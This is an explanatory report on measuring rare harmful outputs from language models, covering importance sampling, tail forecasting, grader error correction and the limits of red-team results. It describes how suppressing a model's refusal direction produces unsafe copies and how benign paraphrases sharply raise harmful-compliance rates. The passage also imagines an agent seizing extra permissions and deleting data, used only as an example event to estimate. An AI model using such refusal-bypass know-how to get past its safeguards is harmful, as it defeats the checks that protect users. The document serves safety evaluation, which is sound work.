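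A harm rate of 1 in 10,000 could mean that every request has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a harmful reply, or that one request in 10,000 always gets a harmful reply and the others never do. In the first case, a user who repeats any request 10,000 times has a 63 percent chance of getting at least one harmful reply. In the second, repeating a request doesn't change the result, and the company could solve the problem by fixing how the model handles one kind of request.

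Most safety tests use many different requests but collect only one or a few replies to each. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much this can miss. They sent 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public test set, 10,000 times each to five small models whose weights (the numbers learned in training) are public. They left out the tricks that attackers use to get around a model's safeguards.

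| Model | Requests with a harmful reply, one attempt | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The single attempt in the middle column is the reply the model gives when it always picks the most probable next word, so it is not a random draw.

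The last column shows the share of requests that produced at least one harmful reply, not the rate of harmful replies. A request counts towards the 74.0 percent for Llama-3.1-8B whether it produced one harmful reply or 5,000. The measure is also very sensitive to false alarms. If the grader wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, about 63 percent of requests would appear to have produced a harmful reply even if none had. Angell and colleagues used a language model as the grader and acknowledge that such graders make mistakes.

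Drawing more replies to each request can also change which model looks safer. Llama-3.1-8B failed on fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B when the researchers drew a few replies to each request, but on more when they drew 1,000.

The wording of a request can matter even more. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, write 25 paraphrases of each request. Grok-3 refused to paraphrase four biosecurity requests, which left 309. The paraphrases were ordinary rewordings, not attempts to trick the model, yet they often changed the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. For example, Llama-3.1-8B had an estimated 1 in 8 million chance of complying when asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, but a 28 percent chance when asked for the leading method to encourage xenophobic stances.

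That paraphrase was the worst of the 25, and 10,000 replies are too few to check a figure of 1 in 8 million. But plain sampling confirmed the general pattern. For 100 of the requests, the researchers drew 100 replies to the original wording and 100 to the worst paraphrase. With Llama-3.1-8B, the share of requests that produced a harmful reply rose from 11 percent with the original wording to 61 percent with the worst paraphrase.

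Testing one wording of a question gives little information about how often a topic produces harmful replies. Suppose 24 wordings each have a 1 in 8 million chance of a harmful reply, and a 25th has a 28 percent chance. If users choose each wording equally often, about 1.1 percent of users will get a harmful reply, almost all of them from the 25th wording.

### Importance sampling, step by step

Plain sampling is a slow way to measure a small p(x). If the probability is 1 in 10,000, a sample of 500 replies will contain no harmful ones about 95 percent of the time. Importance sampling avoids this by drawing replies from a different distribution, where harmful ones are common, and then reweighting them. Auditors do something similar in monetary-unit sampling, which gives large invoices a better chance of selection.

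The tester begins by making an unsafe version of the model, called the proposal, which often gives harmful replies. The tester draws replies from the proposal and grades them. Each harmful reply then receives a weight, which is the probability that the real model would have written that exact reply divided by the probability that the proposal would. Harmless replies count as zero. The estimate is the total of the weights divided by the number of replies:

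estimate = (1/N) × Σ h(y) × p(y) / q(y)

Here N is the number of replies drawn, p(y) and q(y) are the probabilities of reply y under the real model and the proposal, and h(y) is 1 if the reply is harmful and 0 otherwise. The tester can calculate both probabilities because a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each. Multiplying these token probabilities gives the probability of the whole reply.

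Suppose the real model can give a harmful reply to a request in two ways, A and B, with a total probability of 1 in 10,000. The table compares two proposals. Both give harmful replies half the time, but the second almost always does so in way A.

| Reply | Real model | Balanced proposal | Weight | Lopsided proposal | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, way A | 0.00002 | 0.1 | 0.0002 | 0.4999 | 0.00004 |
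| Harmful, way B | 0.00008 | 0.4 | 0.0002 | 0.0001 | 0.8 |
| Harmless | 0.9999 | 0.5 | counts as 0 | 0.5 | counts as 0 |

If the tester draws 500 replies from the balanced proposal, about 250 will be harmful, each with a weight of 0.0002. The weights add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives 0.0001, the correct answer. If 260 replies were harmful, the estimate would be 0.000104, which is only 4% too high. To get an equally precise estimate by plain sampling, the tester would need about 5 million replies.

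The lopsided proposal gives much worse results. In about 95 percent of samples of 500, way B never appears, and the estimate is about 0.00002, a fifth of the true probability. In most of the other samples it appears once, and its weight of 0.8 raises the estimate to about 0.0016, 16 times the true probability. The estimates are right on average, but a tester who runs the procedure once will probably get a figure that is much too low, and the roughly 250 harmful replies in the sample will make it look well supported.

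Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, give a formula that separates the two requirements for a good proposal. If r is the share of the proposal's replies that are harmful, then:

(standard error / true probability)² = (1/N) × [(1 − r)/r + D/r]

D measures how unevenly the proposal raises the probabilities of different harmful replies. It is zero if the proposal multiplies them all by the same factor. In the example, r is 0.5 for both proposals, but D is 0 for the balanced one and about 3,200 for the lopsided one. With 500 replies, the standard error is 4.5 percent of the true probability for the balanced proposal and about 360 percent for the lopsided one, which is hardly better than plain sampling's 450 percent or so.

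Long replies make it harder to build a proposal with even weights because small differences in token probabilities multiply. If the proposal gives every token in a 200-token reply a probability 5 percent lower than the real model does, the reply's weight is about 28,500.

### Unsafe copies of a real model

Angell and colleagues made their proposals by changing the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They recorded the activations for 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and took the difference between the two averages. Earlier research had found that suppressing this "refusal direction" makes a model less likely to refuse.

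A strongly altered model gives more harmful replies, but they are less like those the original model would give. The researchers therefore blended the two models' token probabilities, and switched to the original model alone after the first part of each reply. After the switch, the token probabilities are the same as the original's, so the weight stops changing. They used a tenth of the requests to find the settings that gave the most stable estimates.

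With 500 to 1,000 replies per request, this method gave about the same estimates as plain sampling with 10,000. It also worked for two faults that can appear in answers to innocent questions, inventing facts and flattering the user. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for rarer faults.

The evidence for importance sampling is good for probabilities down to about 1 in 10,000. Below that, the plain samples are too small to check the estimates. If exactly one of 10,000 replies is harmful, the true probability could be anywhere from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800. The researchers also excluded from the comparison any request that produced no harmful replies in a plain sample of 10,000, though importance sampling would be most useful for those requests.

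Changing activations requires access to the model's weights, so a company can do it with its own model, but an outside auditor who can only send requests can't. Angell and colleagues suggest that future methods might need less access, perhaps only the ability to write the start of the model's reply and see the probabilities of the tokens that follow.

To build a proposal this way, the tester also needs examples of the harmful behaviour, which may be hard to get if it is very rare. Yang and colleagues avoid this need by training the proposal, changing its weights to make the event more likely. They guide the training with a signal that is easier to measure than the event itself. For example, if the event is an AI agent gaining extra permissions and then deleting important data, the signal could be the probability that it issues a delete command. The signal can include harmless cases, because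 the tester still grades every reply. But if it leaves out some of the ways the event can happen, the proposal may be skewed towards the others.

Tests of the method covered more than 300 events with known probabilities, some as rare as 1 in a billion. For events between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion that depended on particular tokens appearing in the text, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, including training. After training, 128 samples from the smaller model put 95 percent of estimates within a factor of about 16 of the true probability, on average, for events rarer than 1 in 10 million.

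These events were chosen because their probabilities could be checked, and the two models were small, with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. A harmful plan spread over a long conversation would be much harder to define and cover. Yang and colleagues also warn that the weights in a sample cannot show whether the proposal has missed some way of producing the event. In the example above, a tester who never saw way B would find equal weights and might conclude the estimate was reliable.

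### Forecasting from the worst requests in a test

Importance sampling measures the risk from requests that the tester already has. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) ask how likely the worst request will be to produce a harmful reply when users send many more. They start from the elicitation probability, p(x), which is the chance that request x produces a harmful reply. Ordinary tests record only whether a reply was harmful, so 1,000 clean replies all look the same. Knowing p(x) lets the tester distinguish a request with a 1 in 100 chance of a harmful reply from one with a 1 in a billion chance.

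The method uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. If the highest scores follow a common pattern called a Gumbel tail, the worst score to expect among n requests lies on a straight line:

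worst score among n requests = a + b × ln(n)

The researchers fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the number of requests they expect after release. Suppose a test of 1,000 requests finds that the top 1 percent have at least a 1 in a million chance of a harmful reply, and that the very worst has a chance of 1 in 10,000. A line through those two points gives these forecasts:

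| Number of requests | Worst request's chance of a harmful reply | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1 million | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 | Forecast |

Each tenfold increase in the number of requests shrinks the exponent by a third, so 10⁻⁶ becomes 10⁻⁴, then about 10⁻²·⁷, then about 10⁻¹·⁸.

The fitted line can also forecast the chance of at least one harmful reply across all requests, which can be high even if no single request is very dangerous. If each of 100,000 requests has a 1 in 50,000 chance of producing a harmful reply, the chance of at least one is about 86 percent.

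To test the method on misuse, Jones and colleagues chose 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics and had a language model write 100,000 requests about each. They made forecasts from small subsets of the requests and compared them with results from larger subsets. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 percent of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, including tests with as few as 100 requests, 72 percent were that close. The average error across these settings was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off.

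The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten. The forecasts still can't serve as 95 percent upper bounds, which should be too low no more than 5 percent of the time.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence, such as a statement of which two household products make chlorine gas, instead of the probability of any harmful reply, because a computer can calculate the former in a single step. A model can give the same information in many other words, so the true risk is higher. In a smaller test with 10,000 requests per topic, the researchers drew at least 100 replies to each request and checked them for a keyword. They focused on cases where no request in the test set got a harmful reply more than half the time but a later request did. The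 forecasts predicted that later result in 75 percent of these cases.

The method assumes that requests in the test and after release come from the same distribution. This was true in the experiments because the researchers split a single set of requests at random. It may be roughly true of ordinary users from one month to the next, but it fails if attackers adapt their requests to the model. The line may also bend when extrapolated further than in the experiments. The largest forecasts covered about 900 times as many requests as the test, while forecasting one day of a product with a billion daily requests from a test of 1,000 would mean covering a million times as many.

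Angell and colleagues made a similar forecast from their own estimates. They randomly selected 30 percent of 7,725 paraphrased requests and used them to predict how likely the rest were to include a request above a given level of risk. If F is the share of test requests at or below that level, the chance that at least one of n new requests exceeds it is 1 − Fⁿ. For example, if 1 percent of test requests exceed it, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one of the next 100 will.

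These predictions were accurate, but the test was fairly easy. Each original request had 25 paraphrases, so most of the "new" requests were rewordings of ones already in the test set. The formula also gives a chance of zero for any level of risk that no test request exceeded. To estimate the chance at those levels, the tester needs an extrapolation such as the one by Jones and colleagues.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) fine-tunes AI agents so that this kind of forecast works better on them. During training, it splits each set of tasks into a small group for making the forecast and a large group that represents deployment. If the approach holds up, a company could make a model's risks easier to measure as well as reduce them.

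### How to score an estimate of a very rare event

A tester needs to know how accurate these methods are before relying on them, but accuracy is difficult to check when the true probability is 1 in a billion. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, set up a benchmark where the true probabilities are known. Their models were tiny and always gave the most probable next token, so the only randomness was in the input, a string of random tokens. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs to measure how often it produced particular tokens, and chose tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They then used each method to estimate those probabilities from only about 65,000 runs.

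Two of the methods used importance sampling over inputs, searching for strings that triggered the token and then reweighting. Wu and Hilton point out that this search is a form of red-teaming, and that any red-teaming method can produce an estimate if the tester can calculate the weights. But the method fails if the search finds nothing.

An alternative, activation extrapolation, does not require finding a triggering input. One version splits the activations from each run into two parts and combines every first part with every second part, so 65,000 runs yield about 4.3 billion artificial combinations. A flood planner could do the same with 1,000 days of records by pairing each day's rainfall with every day's tide, which gives a million combinations. The result is wrong if rainfall and tide are related, for example because storms raise both.

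In Wu and Hilton's experiments, importance sampling did best, and both approaches beat plain sampling. But importance sampling often gave an estimate of exactly zero, for which their scoring formula is undefined, so they adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities, which a real-world tester would not have.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) replaces the formula with one that gives an estimate of zero a large but finite penalty. The new formula also has a setting for how much more to penalize underestimating a risk than overestimating it. At one setting, an estimate ten times too low gets the same penalty as one ten times too high. At another, which closely matches Wu and Hilton's formula, the low estimate gets nearly five times the penalty of the high one.

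The best method depended on how heavily underestimates were penalized relative to overestimates. Parulekar and Liu's new method breaks a rare event into a series of more common steps. If one case in ten passes each step, nine steps lead to an event with a probability of 1 in a billion. When both errors were penalized equally, the new method performed best on two of the three model sizes and tied with activation extrapolation on the third. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, activation extrapolation performed best because it tends to overestimate.

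A company could therefore make a method look better by choosing the penalty after seeing the results. It should fix the penalty beforehand. A heavy penalty on underestimates makes sense for a catastrophic harm.

Even the benchmark's "true" values are uncertain for the rarest events. An event with a probability of 1 in a billion occurs about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so the standard error is about 48 percent of the estimated probability. Parulekar and Liu tested only models with one to four layers, and they describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not as certified limits on harm.

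### Where to spend repeated tests

A tester with a limited budget has to choose between trying more requests and repeating the same ones. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, show that the right choice depends on what the tester wants to find out. They sent each of 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a public safety test, to two small models, first five times and then 150 times in a separate run.

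| Result | Qwen 2.5 7B, 5 replies | Qwen 2.5 7B, 150 replies | Gemma 3n E4B, 5 replies | Gemma 3n E4B, 150 replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe share of replies | 7.50% | 7.54% | 0.63% | 0.63% |
| Prompts with at least one unsafe reply | 771 | 1,554 | 84 | 290 |

Collecting thirty times as many replies barely changed the overall rate, but it doubled the number of prompts known to fail for Qwen and more than tripled it for Gemma. A tester estimating an average harm rate should therefore spend the budget on new requests. Repeating requests helps find which ones can fail.

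Repeating every prompt 150 times takes a lot of computation, so Broadwater and Broadwater tried to predict which prompts would fail among those that had produced no unsafe replies in five attempts. A statistical model trained on the results of other prompts ranked these by their wording and meaning. The top tenth of the ranking contained 25.4 percent of the prompts that later failed for Qwen and 18.7 percent for Gemma. A random tenth would have contained about 10 percent.

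Much simpler rankings did nearly as well as the statistical model. For Qwen, ranking prompts by similarity to ones that had already failed found 2.4 times as many failures as choosing prompts at random, compared with 2.5 times for the model.

The ranking still missed about three quarters of the hidden failures for Qwen and more than four fifths for Gemma. The grader is another weakness, since it agreed with a human on only 80 percent of 200 replies. Broadwater and Broadwater also caution that finding failures efficiently does not certify that a model is safe. The tester cannot treat the results from the top tenth as a harm rate, because about 41 percent of the Qwen prompts in that group later failed, compared with 16 percent of all the prompts that had looked clean.

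### Claims that a plain sample cannot support

Suppose a tester draws 1,000 requests at random from a log, gets one reply to each and finds nothing harmful. The upper bound on the harm rate is 0.3 percent. Now suppose the tester measures p(x) perfectly for each of those requests and finds that it is always below 1 in 10,000. Up to 0.3 percent of all requests could still be of a kind that the sample missed and that always gets a harmful reply, so the upper bound would be about 0.31 percent, no better than before. Importance sampling over replies removes the uncertainty about which reply the model gives, but not about which request arrives.

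Importance sampling supports a much more precise claim about a particular request. If 1,000 replies sampled normally from the model are all harmless, the tester can say only that the probability of a harmful reply is below 0.3 percent. With 1,000 replies sampled from a good proposal distribution, the tester can estimate a probability of 1 in 10,000 and distinguish it from 1 in 1,000.

This is an estimate, not an upper bound, because its extra precision depends entirely on trusting the proposal, which may have missed a common way of producing harm. The tester could guard against that by drawing a random tenth of the replies from the real model, which keeps every weight at 10 or below. But harmful replies of a kind that never appeared in 1,000 draws could still make up 0.3 percent of what this mixture produces, and each could have a weight of 10. The guaranteed upper bound would then be 3 percent,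 ten times the bound from a plain sample of the same size.

That trust can be worthwhile when a company knows which requests are dangerous. Suppose 1 request in 10,000 asks for help with a biological weapon. If importance sampling on a random sample of 500 such requests gives an average probability of 1 in 1,000 that the model provides usable instructions, these requests lead to an estimated 1 harmful reply per 10 million requests overall. At 1,000 replies per sampled request, the estimate takes 500,000 replies instead of 30 million. It leaves out any dangerous requests that the company failed to recognise, so the company would need to sample the remaining traffic separately.

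Tail extrapolation can forecast the risk from requests that nobody has sent yet, which a count of harmful replies cannot do. A company could report that the worst of its next 90,000 requests will probably have about a 1 in 60 chance of a harmful reply, along with the method's record of past errors. It could also add a safety margin, such as multiplying every forecast by ten. In the tests by Jones and colleagues that extrapolated from 900 to 90,000 requests, this margin would have put the forecast at or above the true value at least 86 percent of the time, though that may still fall short of the 95 percent that auditors often require.

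## Mistakes in deciding which outputs are harmful

Most of the calculations so far assume that the grader labels every output correctly. Companies usually need a language model to grade large samples, and these models make mistakes. Grading mistakes are a non-sampling risk, so a larger sample doesn't reduce the error they cause. When harmful outputs are rare, that error can be much larger than the sampling error.

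### False alarms

Suppose 1 in 10,000 outputs is harmful, and the grader catches 90 percent of harmful outputs but wrongly flags 0.1 percent of harmless ones. A random sample of a million outputs would give roughly these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 1,000 | 998,900 | 999,900 |
| Total | 1,090 | 998,910 | 1,000,000 |

The measured harm rate is about 0.11 percent, eleven times the true rate, and only about 8 percent of the flags are correct. An ordinary 95 percent confidence interval would run from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, so the company would be very confident in the wrong figure.

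False alarms also make improvements look smaller than they are. If the previous model's harm rate was 2 in 10,000, the new model has halved it, but the measured rate falls by only about 8 percent.

Pinterest has the same problem when it measures how often users see content that breaks its rules. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) calculate that if 0.1 percent of views are violations, a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent makes about half of all flags wrong. They therefore write the grader's instructions mainly to reduce false positives, as long as the grader still catches enough violations.

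Some of the things AI companies measure are even rarer. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.01 percent of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and warns that small changes in measurement can significantly change such figures.

### Missed harms

A sample with no flags is much weaker evidence of a low harm rate when the grader misses most harmful outputs. If a grader catches only 20 percent of them and flags none of 299 outputs, the upper bound on the flag rate is 1 percent, but the upper bound on the harm rate is five times that, or 5 percent. To lower it to 1 percent, the tester would need about 1,500 outputs with no flags.

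*Catching One in Five* (2026) describes this problem in AI agents that handle customers' transactions. The automated grader recognised only about a fifth of the known failure patterns, and in one test it reported no failures at all. The paper concludes that one cannot infer the true rate from a reported rate near zero. It estimates that if such a grader flagged one case in ten, the true failure rate could be 29 to 56 percent. This range is only illustrative, because the researchers measured the grader's accuracy on failure patterns, not individual replies.

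The two kinds of mistake partly offset each other. The grader in the first example overstates harm rates below about 1 percent and understates higher ones.

### Correcting the measured rate

Epidemiologists have long had to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The standard correction comes from Rogan and Gladen's *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). It uses the test's sensitivity, the share of true cases it detects, and its specificity, the share of healthy people it correctly clears. For a grader, flagged outputs are a mixture of correct flags and false alarms:

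measured rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the first example, the corrected harm rate is (0.00109 + 0.999 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.999 − 1), or 0.0001, which matches the true rate. But the tester has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from outputs that people have labelled, and errors in those estimates carry over to the corrected rate. If the estimated false-positive rate is higher than the measured rate, the formula gives a negative harm rate, which is impossible.

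The standard error of the corrected rate θ includes a term for each source of uncertainty:

(standard error)² = [m(1 − m)/n + S(1 − S)θ²/a + C(1 − C)(1 − θ)²/b] / (S + C − 1)²

Here *m* is the measured rate among *n* graded outputs, *S* is the sensitivity estimated from *a* harmful outputs, and *C* is the specificity estimated from *b* harmless ones.

Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, apply the correction to a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3 percent, tested positive for HIV. The corrected figure is 2.4 percent, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. If they had known the test's accuracy exactly, the standard error would have been 1.6 points. Most of the uncertainty comes from estimating the specificity from 32 people without HIV.

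The same thing happens with rare harms, even if people label many more outputs. Suppose people check 5,000 harmless outputs and find that the grader wrongly flagged five. The estimated false-positive rate is 0.1 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be from 0.03 to 0.23 percent. The corrected harm rate could then be from zero to about 8.5 in 10,000, even though the grader has labelled a million outputs.

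To estimate a harm rate of 1 in 10,000 to within half its value with the grader, people would have to check about 1.9 million harmless outputs. If they instead labelled a random sample themselves without mistakes, they would need only about 154,000 outputs. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) derive a general condition for when the corrected grader is more precise than the same number of human labels. Under this condition, a grader with equal sensitivity and specificity must be at least about 93 percent accurate when the true rate is 10 percent, 99 percent when it is 1 percent, and 99.99 percent when it is 1 in 10,000.

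*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses the grader's error rates to adjust the pass mark instead of the measured rate. If the tolerable rate is 1 percent and the grader catches 90 percent of harmful outputs but wrongly flags 2 percent of harmless ones, a model exactly at the limit would have a measured rate of 2.88 percent. The test then lowers the pass mark to allow for uncertainty about the grader's error rates. If those are estimated from 100 harmful and 1,000 harmless outputs, the pass mark is about 2.2 percent, however many outputs the grader labels. A model would need a true harm rate below about 0.2 percent to have an even chance of passing. Feng and colleagues warn that their approximations may be less accurate when failures are rare.

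Measuring a grader's error rates on one model and reusing them for later models may save money, but it can reverse a comparison between models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows this in a test on biology questions, where the graders were much better at judging one model's answers than another's. Applying the error rates measured on one model to both made the more accurate model appear worse, with high confidence. A company that reused error rates measured on an old model could likewise conclude that a safer new model was more harmful.

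### Having people check part of the sample

Two-stage designs avoid much of this difficulty. The grader labels a large sample, and people then check a random part of it. In the first example, people could check all 1,090 flagged outputs and find the 90 harmful ones. They could also check a random 30,000 of the unflagged outputs, and about 74 percent of the time they would find no harmful ones. In that case, the upper bound on the total harm rate would be about 1.9 in 10,000. A plain random sample would typically need about 70,000 human labels to give a bound that low.

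*Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) recommends a similar method for social media platforms. A classifier sorts comments into groups, and people label a random sample from each. Because people make the final decision, a poor classifier makes the estimate less precise but cannot bias it.

Prediction-powered inference combines the labels differently. The name comes from Angelopoulos and colleagues' *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023). The tester averages the grader's labels over the whole sample, then corrects this figure using the outputs that people have checked:

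estimate = average grader label + average of (human label − grader label)

Suppose the grader flags 8 percent of 100,000 outputs. People label a random sample of 1,000 and call 50 harmful, but the grader had flagged 78 of the same 1,000. The correction is (50 − 78)/1,000, or −2.8 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 5.2 percent. Estimates made this way are right on average even if the grader is badly biased.

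But bad graders make the estimate less precise. In the 1-in-10,000 example, the grader disagrees with people about ten times as often as a harmful output occurs, so the method needs about ten times as many human labels as a plain random sample. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by giving less informative graders less weight. With the best weight, about 0.08, the tester needs 7 percent fewer human labels than without a grader. For rare harms, the reduction in human labels is roughly the share of harmful outputs the grader flags multiplied by the share of its flags that are correct. If the grader wrongly flagged only 0.001 percent of harmless outputs, the reduction would be about 81 percent.

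The human-checked outputs must come from the same population as the rest. Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference becomes biased if the checked set has a different harm rate from the rest, for example because the company added extra harmful outputs to it. The Rogan-Gladen correction still works when the harm rates differ, but only if the grader's error rates are the same in both sets.

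Human reviewers make mistakes too. If they wrongly call 1 percent of harmless outputs harmful, a check of 30,000 unflagged outputs will produce about 300 false alarms. A second review of each would leave about three, if the two reviewers' mistakes were independent. Dobi and colleagues found that in Pinterest's tests, a majority vote of three reviewers was more accurate than a single reviewer on both policies they examined.

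### How often graders are wrong

When harm is rare, a high rate of agreement with people can make a grader look better at detecting harm than it is. Hu, Wei and Atluri (2026), in *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, tested GPT-5 as a grader on 1,250 replies that people had labelled for four categories of harm, which made 5,000 decisions. GPT-5 agreed with them 93.4 percent of the time. But people had found harm in only 146 of the decisions, so a grader that called everything safe would have agreed with them 97.1 percent of the time. GPT-5 flagged 303 decisions as harmful, including only 70 of the 146, and missed the other 76.

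Other tests give very different error rates. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) compared four specialised safety graders with the majority view of three people on 50 harmful and 50 harmless replies. *SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that process speech, checked its grader on 500 replies. All 43 of the grader's false alarms were refusals that also discussed the topic, for example by explaining why the request was dangerous.

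*Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) checked its grader on 270 replies and reports a false-positive rate of 3.7 percent, calculated as a share of all replies. The Rogan-Gladen correction needs the share of harmless replies that the grader wrongly flagged, which works out to about 13 percent from the paper's other figures.

| Grader | Harmful cases missed | Harmless cases wrongly flagged |
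|---|---|---|
| WildGuard (Eiras and colleagues) | 2% | 12% |
| LLaMA Guard (Eiras and colleagues) | 4% | 12% |
| HarmBench (Eiras and colleagues) | 12% | 22% |
| ShieldGemma (Eiras and colleagues) | 50% | 10% |
| GPT-5 (Hu and colleagues) | 52% | 4.8% |
| Grader in *SARSteer* | 1.6% | 14% |
| Grader in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* | about 13% | about 13% |

Even the lowest false-positive rate in the table is 48 times the 0.1 percent in the first example. But these tests contain many borderline replies, and ordinary conversations about recipes or homework should be much easier to grade. In OpenAI's study of real ChatGPT traffic, the grader flagged about 0.31 percent of replies for prohibited content, so its false-positive rate there cannot have been much higher than that, though most of those flags could still have been wrong.

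A grader's accuracy can also change with the style of the replies. When Eiras and colleagues had a language model rewrite the replies as stories, people's labels stayed the same, but the share of harmful replies that HarmBench missed rose from 12 to 36 percent.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested graders on replies to requests designed to get around models' safeguards. People labelled 6,642 replies that one grader had flagged and judged only 1,437 (22 percent) harmful. On a balanced subset of these replies, four other graders did only slightly better than chance. The study left out replies that the first grader had passed, so it covers unusually difficult cases and cannot show how many harmful replies that grader missed.

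The same study found that graders sometimes agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong. Voting helps only if the graders make different mistakes. It did help at Pinterest, where a majority vote of three models was generally more accurate than a typical single model.

Many studies report Cohen's kappa, which adjusts the agreement between two graders for chance. It is 1 when they always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance. Two graders that each flag a random 10 percent of replies would agree on 82 percent of them, but their kappa would be 0. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a study of AI counselling, the grader agreed with experts on 78 to 87 percent of replies, but kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39.

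Average agreement can hide large differences between kinds of harm. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) compared three models' ratings with a human consensus on replies to users showing signs of psychosis. Kappa was 0.56 to 0.75 overall but ranged from 0.34 to 1.00 on individual criteria. In *IndicSafe* (2026), a test in South Asian languages, kappa ranged from 0.56 for ambiguous requests to 0.71 for harmful instructions.

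Graders can also report similar harm rates while flagging different replies. In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), three graders flagged 14, 17 and 20 percent of replies on average, but kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.47 to 0.66 between pairs of graders.

### When people disagree about what is harmful

All these corrections assume that human labels are correct, but even experts often disagree. When OpenAI had clinicians judge whether replies about mental health were desirable, they agreed with each other only 71 to 77 percent of the time.

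Some of this disagreement comes from carelessness, which training and second reviews can reduce, and some reflects real differences between people. In *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), raters scored how harmful they found AI-generated images on a scale from 0 to 4. Women gave an average of 1.08 and men 0.85, while Black raters gave 1.2 and white raters 0.77. The question also affected the scores, which were higher when raters were asked how harmful other people would find the images.

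A company therefore has to decide whose judgement counts and how to combine different views. Suppose a large, varied panel rates 10,000 outputs. A majority considers 50 of them harmful, and at least a fifth of the panel considers 300 harmful. The harm rate is 0.5 percent if the company requires a majority to call an output harmful, and 3 percent if it requires only a fifth. A larger sample would make both figures more precise, but it would not bring them closer together or show which rule is right.

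*A Coin Flip for Safety* counts a reply as harmful if the model tries to comply with a harmful request, even if the instructions it gives would not work. This definition makes sense for testing whether a model refuses, but a regulator concerned with injuries might count only instructions that work.

The company should settle these questions before it sees the results, just as an auditor defines a deviation in advance. It should also keep the individual ratings so that readers who prefer a different rule can recalculate the harm rate. *SimBench* (2025) describes a public dataset that allows this, with 990 conversations and an average of 72 ratings for each question about them.

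## Why red-team results are not a random sample

Even if the grader were perfect and everyone accepted the definition of harm, an upper bound on the harm rate would still depend on how the tester chose the outputs. Red-teamers search for inputs that make a model produce harmful outputs, and when one input fails they try another, so the outputs they collect are not a random sample.

The sample-size formulas assume that the tester knows each output's chance of selection, that the population and failure rate stay constant, and that one result does not affect the next. Red-teaming violates these assumptions, and so do attacks on a model after its release.

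### Choosing inputs instead of drawing them

Monetary-unit sampling favours large invoices and importance sampling favours harmful replies, but in both cases the tester knows each item's chance of selection and can correct for it. A red-teamer who tries 40 wordings and reports the one that worked doesn't know that chance, so no correction can turn the result into a harm rate.

A harm rate is an average across inputs, weighted by how often users send each one, whereas a red team looks for the input most likely to get a harmful reply. Finding an input that gets a harmful reply 90 percent of the time shows that the maximum probability is at least 90 percent, but not whether anyone else will ever send that input.

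Suppose two models each have one dangerous input and answer everything else safely.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous input's chance of a harmful reply | 90% | 5% |
| Share of requests that use it | 1 in 90,000 | 1 in 50 |
| Harm rate | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

A red team would probably judge model A more dangerous, although model B's users receive a hundred times as many harmful replies. The average matters more for harms such as insults, but the maximum matters more for usable weapon instructions, because a determined person needs to obtain them only once.

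### When a working attack spreads

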